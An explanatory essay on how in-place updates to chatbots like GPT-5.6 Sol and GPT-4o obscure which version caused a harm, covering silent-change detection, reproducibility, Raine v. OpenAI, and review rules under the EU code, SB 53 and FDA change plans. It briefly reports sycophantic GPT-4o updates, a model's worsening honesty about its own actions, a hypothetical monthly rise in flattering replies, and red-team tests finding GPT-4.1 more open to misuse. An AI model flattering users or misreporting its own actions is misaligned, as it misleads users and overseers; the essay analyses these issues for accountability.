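Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer can try to hold the developer responsible. To do so, they need to know which version of the model gave the answer, what the developer knew about that version, and who approved it. They also need a way to run that version again, because a model's answers vary and one bad reply doesn't show whether the fault was a fluke or something the developer should have caught.

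Critics argue that constant updating makes it harder for outsiders to tell which version of a model did what. They are largely right today, though much of the difficulty comes from missing records rather than the pace of updates.

### One name, several models

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, users reported that the company had lowered the model's reasoning setting without notice. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, said the company had briefly reduced the model's reasoning for a test and then restored it. His team was trying out different levels, especially for tasks that involve several agents.

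OpenAI lowered the setting and then restored it. Android Authority doesn't report when the test began, how far the setting fell or how many people it affected, so someone who got a bad answer that week can't tell whether the test contributed.

At the same time, OpenAI also cut the amount of text the model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 272,000. On 12 July, Sottiaux also announced changes that would make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, with "exact impact to be quantified and shared" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

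OpenAI found that turning on two API settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, a test of simple video games, without any change to the model's weights. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can keep working.

The public can also learn less from an outside evaluation when a model changes but keeps its name. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested the final June checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its results don't automatically apply to the revised model that ChatGPT began using under the same name in August.

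Even a developer may struggle to work out what happened. In October 2025 Sottiaux and his colleagues investigated complaints that the coding agent Codex had got worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), they reported a mixture of gradual changes in behaviour and smaller faults, with no single large cause.

### Comparisons with a moving baseline

A system card should help outsiders establish what the developer knew at release. But when OpenAI compares a new model with an older one, it generally uses the latest version of the older model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that the older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those in previous cards.

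Suppose a model scores 90% on a safety test at launch, and in-place updates gradually lower this to 86%. Its successor scores 88%. The successor's card will show a two-point improvement over the updated model, although the successor is two points worse than the version first described to the public. Updates can also improve the old model so much that a good successor looks like a step back.

The variation isn't always slight, as GPT-5.5 Instant's recovery on gore showed. Readers can see that recovery only because OpenAI's August card lists the launch version and both updates separately, rather than in a single "GPT-5.5 Instant" column.

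Using the latest version makes sense because it shows what users will gain or lose on the day they switch. But tracing a decline over time also requires the launch version.

Changes in method cause a similar problem. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content. By June 2026 the company had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future.

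Reasoning settings also make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most people use ChatGPT that way, and ran the tests of dangerous abilities at the highest. Neither set of tests directly measured the middle settings that paying users could choose with the new effort slider.

### What a business customer can check

A company that uses a model through an API can often choose a fixed snapshot, but it has to trust the provider not to change it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers publish about changes to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions. Five documented a fixed version that customers could choose, and only two published a list of which snapshot each general model name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since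 May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

Abraham and Bucknall then tried to connect each provider's latest safety report to the model it was serving. For this to work, the report had to name a unique version that was still available and describe the tests well enough for someone to repeat them. Seven of the nine providers published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the report. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and the average was 16.4. One person scored the providers from public documents and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores are open to argument.

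Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use, which might discourage outsiders from testing. The scorecard has no section on who approved a change. The public learned about the internal objections to the April 2025 GPT-4o update partly because employees talked to journalists.

Without better information from the provider, a customer may not know whether there was an update. Chishti and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the same database code on two consecutive days. The first answer passed all their tests, but the second failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected an unannounced change to the serving software. Ordinary variation between answers could also explain the failure, and the web interface they used didn't show a fixed version. They recommend that customers record the model's name and the time with every test, which at least narrows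 down when a fault began.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to check whether a model has changed. An early one, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares samples of text from two APIs, or from one API at two times, and tests whether they are likely to come from the same model. It needs a lot of text, so constant monitoring is expensive.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, needed only one letter. They sent a model the prompt "x" and asked for a single token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithm of the probability of each likely token. These values wobble even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers repeated the request, averaged the values for each token and calculated

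S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

They then randomly shuffled the "before" and "after" results many times. If shuffling rarely produced a difference as large as S, they concluded that the model had changed.

Only 23% of the reachable API services on a large marketplace returned the probabilities of the model's output words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that uses only the words themselves. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, though, two words are tied for most likely, and the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie.

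Both teams tested their methods on open models they had altered. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study, which used a partly different set of models.

| What the outsider compares | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
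|---|---|---|
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer text samples (*Model Equality Testing*) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Tied first words | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Suppose two words are tied and the tester samples the model three times. An unchanged model will give the same word all three times in 2 × (½)³ = 25% of checks, which the tester would mistake for a broken tie. Taking ten samples reduces the false alarm rate to 0.2%, but hourly checks would still produce about 17 false alarms a year. The tester is much less likely to miss a broken tie, provided they took plenty of samples at the start.

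To limit false alarms, the 2026 team used up to five prompts per service and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight changes among 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, so that change wasn't silent. The four-day rule would also miss an experiment that the provider reversed in under four days.

The 2025 team watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on the 19 OpenAI services, and 34 involved models with published weights, which people might expect to be the most stable. The team doesn't know how many of the 37 were real. When it asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

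These methods can show that something changed, but not what or whether it did any harm. New hardware can trigger them as easily as new training. They also monitor APIs, so they can't show which version of ChatGPT a particular person was using.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) may have detected a change in a supposedly fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. It measured how strongly the model, acting as a judge, influenced the preferences of other AI agents. In May 2026 the average effect over eight runs was 1.18. In June, with the same dated snapshot and procedure, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers considered a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in the serving software or in their own test could also produce zeros, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had seen no change in the same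 snapshot between June and December 2025.

### Repeating a study

Researchers usually lose access to a model because the provider retires it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in medical research papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. About a third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. At least 170 papers used the original GPT-5, which is due to be retired on 11 December 2026. These figures exclude papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which nobody could match to a version.

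The problem extends beyond medicine. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat software-engineering studies, at least four of which had used a model that no longer existed. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the research team could no longer query ten of the 15 models in its own study.

Developers can retire a model whether they make major releases or small updates, but an in-place update can invalidate a result while the model's name is still available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends models with published weights, because a researcher who saves a copy can always run the same version. For commercial models, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) advises researchers to report the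 exact version and the date, run each task several times, and check whether a repeat study falls within a range set in advance. Repeated runs and a preset range allow for random variation, but researchers still can't rerun a version that is no longer available.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, ahead of a rival announcement by Google. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written rules for conversations about suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025.

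OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. No court had ruled on the claims by then. Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o were filed the same month.

Versions matter in Raine's case because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between the autumn of 2024, when he began using ChatGPT, and his death. The notorious sycophantic update came two weeks after he died, so it can't have contributed. The late-March version, which was also sycophantic, was in use for roughly his last two weeks.

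The claim about rushed testing concerns the original GPT-4o, a major release. If it is true, major releases aren't always tested carefully. Because OpenAI later updated the model in place, it could say that its May 2024 tests reveal little about the changed model. The family could reply that OpenAI should then show how it tested each later version. To connect the February 2025 rule change to a particular conversation, the family would need to know when OpenAI trained a model on the new rules and when that model reached Raine.

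Unlike a user, customer or researcher, a court can order a company to produce internal records. But the order helps only if the company recorded which version produced each reply and kept a copy of that version.

### Could frequent updates leave a better record?

Supporters of frequent updates can argue that many small, well-documented versions make a harm easier to trace than one large release. With OpenAI's August card, for example, someone who had a harmful conversation about self-harm in mid-June 2026 can look up how the May update scored on that subject and see that the version released on 24 June did much better. With one release a year, there might be a single score for the whole period and no sign that the developer knew how to improve it.

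For outsiders to tell which version did what, the developer has to log the version, system prompt, reasoning setting and any experiment behind each reply. Storing these records needn't be expensive. At 100 bytes per reply, a service that sends a billion replies a day would add 100 gigabytes daily. Storing old models is cheap too. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so twelve monthly versions would need 24 terabytes.

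If the old versions are still available, an investigator can estimate which one was responsible even when the log is incomplete. Suppose a user was equally likely to have been using either of two versions. The investigator replays the conversation 1,000 times on each, and the first gives the harmful reply 20 times and the second gives it once. The chance that the first version was responsible is then 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If the counts were 12 and 10, it would be about 55%. Small updates will often produce versions this similar, which makes it harder to identify who approved the version at fault. The uncertainty matters less to the victim, since either version was about equally likely to do the harm.

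Fixed snapshots make it easier to tell which version did what, but they can keep known faults in use. A company that stayed on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 knew exactly which model it had but lacked the June version's stronger safeguards. A developer can avoid this conflict by withdrawing a faulty version from general use and keeping a copy for investigators. OpenAI apparently keeps some old versions already, since its August 2026 comparison included the default model from March.

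## When does a changed model need a new safety review?

Good records help investigators after someone has been harmed, but preventing harm requires deciding in advance which changes to a model need a new review. Most rules base this on the size of the change, so a new or heavily changed model gets a full review and a minor update doesn't.

Many small changes can get past such a rule, as in bio-creep, even when nobody is trying to avoid a review.

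Reviewing every change delays repairs. GPT-5.5 Instant's performance on gore was at its worst for 23 days in May 2026, until an update largely fixed the problem. If OpenAI had needed another 20 working days to review the finished update, the problem would have lasted about 51 days. A developer that faced this delay every time would probably combine its repairs into larger updates, whose faults would be harder to trace.

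### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API without a system card, or safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* quotes the company's reason: "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". A frontier model is usually one of the most capable of its time. GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's best overall, but it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that these gains made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards were voluntary. In 2023 OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

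A model can be less capable than the best one and still behave differently from the model it replaces. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 would need more explicit prompts, but adding the recommended wording to an existing prompt didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding faults, and its results don't show that GPT-4.1 could do anything more dangerous than GPT-4o. Still, businesses switching models would have wanted to know about the difference, and a system card was the obvious place to describe it.

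OpenAI's line also did not depend on how many people would use the model. In May 2025 the company brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and gave everyone GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version. The line would not have triggered a review of the sycophantic GPT-4o update either, which OpenAI began rolling out ten days after it first released GPT-4.1, because nobody would have called that update a new frontier model.

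### What OpenAI tested again in August 2026

Sixteen months later, OpenAI published a 28-page system card for its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran new tests of disallowed content, health answers and factual errors, but relied partly on July's results to assess dangerous abilities.

OpenAI skipped its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research because the revised Sol had scored much like the July version on several general tests. It also skipped one of three tests for the most serious biological risks. The other two results were already below their warning levels, so the third couldn't have changed the majority verdict. For hacking, OpenAI tested near-final versions of the models and said that it had added no new training meant to improve hacking skills before release. The published results support the view that the two versions were similar. For example,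 on a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, the revised Sol scored 5.3%, compared with 7.6% in July and a warning level of 30%.

This is a sensible way to review an update, since repeating every test could take weeks. But it works only if the developer compares the new version with one that went through the full set of tests.

OpenAI had handled the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant less formally. That update changed the scores for disallowed content about three times as much as the August update did, but OpenAI published the May scores ten weeks later, in the August card.

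### Where the law draws the line

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories had to follow the code from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026.

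The chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market, and again if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, although it can reuse any parts that still apply. One such reason is that the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools "have changed or will change materially, such as through further post-training". If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

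Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as fixed dates or stages of training. For its most capable models, it must also send regulators an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

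To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. A developer therefore can't justify a new version just by comparing it with the previous one if the previous one skipped the full assessment.

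The main weakness is the word "materially". The European Commission set no numerical threshold for it, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the National Law Review lists its reporting duty among those already in force. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report on "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" by the time they deploy it. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

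The law doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Kodama and Chen note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a precise definition would be easier to enforce against them. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update certain definitions, such as "frontier model", but "substantially modified" isn't one of them.

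SB 53 adds up small changes to decide whether a model is a frontier model, but not to decide whether a model has changed substantially. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. If a model starts at 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations and each monthly update adds 0.005 × 10²⁶, the eleventh update takes it over the limit. Under this definition, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have been true or false depending on how much computing power was used to train it.

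New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have to write more detailed frameworks than California requires and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar, so the RAISE Act will probably leave the same doubt about modified models.

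### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules. It doesn't define "substantially modified". It explains when OpenAI will update a report, but only for models covered by EU law. The company may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, though it doesn't promise to.

OpenAI's account of the six-month rule is also looser than the EU code. Under the code, a developer can skip the report on the grounds that the model is unchanged only if its abilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed". OpenAI will skip it if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed". OpenAI's wording leaves out tendencies, which in the code include making things up and acting against people's intentions. These can get worse while ability stays the same or improves, as happened with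 GPT-6.1 Astra's honesty about its own actions. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it thought such a change had undermined its case for accepting the risks.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that a new compliance framework would cover the law's requirements and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also asked for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified". Like SB 53, that law would need a definition of substantial modification.

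In 2024, two companies had rules that addressed the accumulation of small changes. Anthropic's October policy called for a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if none of them had seemed important. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Elapsed time is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, but a developer can't avoid a time-based review by splitting an update into smaller pieces.

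Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's main reason, which is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The new version keeps a form of the calendar rule by calling for a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies more on judgement, calling for further assessment of later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

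METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists both companies among the twelve with published policies. These policies typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit the company to testing whether its models are approaching them. Testing against a fixed threshold can detect slow growth as well as a sudden jump, but only if the developer keeps testing.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

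The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical software that manufacturers retrain. Under its usual rules, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In its guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to assess small changes together by comparing the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, even if they have sold several versions since.

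Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The part on making and testing changes covers the new data, the retraining method, the scores a new version must reach and how updates will reach users.

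Suppose a company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new scans, provided the software still catches at least 90% of strokes and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy patients. The company would check both figures on scans it had kept out of training, overall and separately by sex, age group and make of scanner. The plan might also let the company add a new make of scanner after similar tests.

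An update that follows the plan and passes its tests needs no new application. The company can't use the plan to release an update that fails. The usual rules apply to any change the plan doesn't describe. For example, recommending treatment would be a new use of the stroke software, so the plan wouldn't cover it. Changing the plan itself normally requires a new application.

The law also guards against bio-creep between products. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is about as safe and effective as an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes.

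### Could a chatbot have such a plan?

Much of the procedure would carry over to chatbots. In January a developer could write a plan listing the kinds of update it expected to make that year, such as changes of tone and repairs to known faults. The plan could set the tests each update must pass and name a fixed version to compare it with. It could also let the developer roll back immediately, without further testing, to any version that had passed a full review.

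The EU code already contains a weak form of the FDA plan. Developers must describe in their model reports how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. That description is only a forecast, whereas an FDA plan sets limits that an update has to meet.

The stroke software has one narrow job with answers that doctors can check, while people ask a chatbot about almost anything. Changes to a chatbot are also hard to confine. When Usama and Qadir gave models narrow updates, most of the answers that changed were outside the intended subject. If a plan allowed "changes of tone", an update meant to change only tone could still affect other answers. A chatbot plan would therefore have to set limits on the results of a wide range of tests, whatever the purpose of the update.

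Even a wide range of tests covers only the faults somebody has thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the GPT-4o update would have passed under a plan built from its existing tests. The FDA can send back a plan that lacks important tests, but under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and doesn't need official approval for it.

### Twelve minor updates

Suppose a developer completes a full review on 1 January, when the model scores 20% on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. At the end of each month the developer releases an update that raises the score by two points, so it reaches 44% by the end of December. The developer treats any change of less than five points as minor. The share of replies that flatter the user also rises by half a point a month, from 4% to 10%.

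Most of the rules would treat these updates differently depending on which earlier version the developer compares them with. Every update is minor compared with the previous month's version, but the third differs from January's by six points.

| Rule | Version used for comparison | When a review or report is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, material change | Not stated outright, but the last assessed version fits best | Before the third update, or never if the developer compares month with month |
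| EU code, six-month rule | The version in the last report | By 1 July, after six updates |
| California's SB 53 | The developer decides | Before the third update, or never |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Not in 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework | The version in the last report | OpenAI decides at six months |
| Anthropic's policy | None needed | A risk report by 1 July |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The developer's judgement | Before the third update, or never |
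| FDA-style plan with a five-point limit | The reviewed version | Before the third update |

Comparing a changed model with the last assessed version fits the EU code best because the developer's case for accepting the risks was about that version. The six-month rule is clearer, but it applies only to a developer's most capable models, so it might not cover an everyday chatbot if the same company sells a stronger model for difficult work. The exemption for a more capable model due within a month could also cause problems if a developer claimed that each monthly update was such a model. The European Commission treats different versions as forms of the same model in most contexts, which weakens that claim but doesn't rule it out.

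Probably none of these rules would cover the increase in flattery, except an FDA-style plan that included a test for it. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, the increase would add 60 million flattering replies daily. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so harm to many separate users wouldn't count. The closest category in the EU code is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks developers may handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. The code does list public mental health among the things developers should consider when they look for systemic risks, so a regulator could argue that a large enough increase in flattery counts as a risk to public mental health.

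For the laboratory skills, a developer could require a new review whenever an update would move the model's score five points or more from that of the last fully reviewed version. The developer would then hold four reviews in the year, before the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth updates. The EU code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. At 20 days each, four reviews would take 80 working days, while reviewing every update would take 240, or nearly the whole working year. Most repairs could also be released without waiting for a review, because an update that moves a score back towards the reviewed version's score reduces the difference between them.
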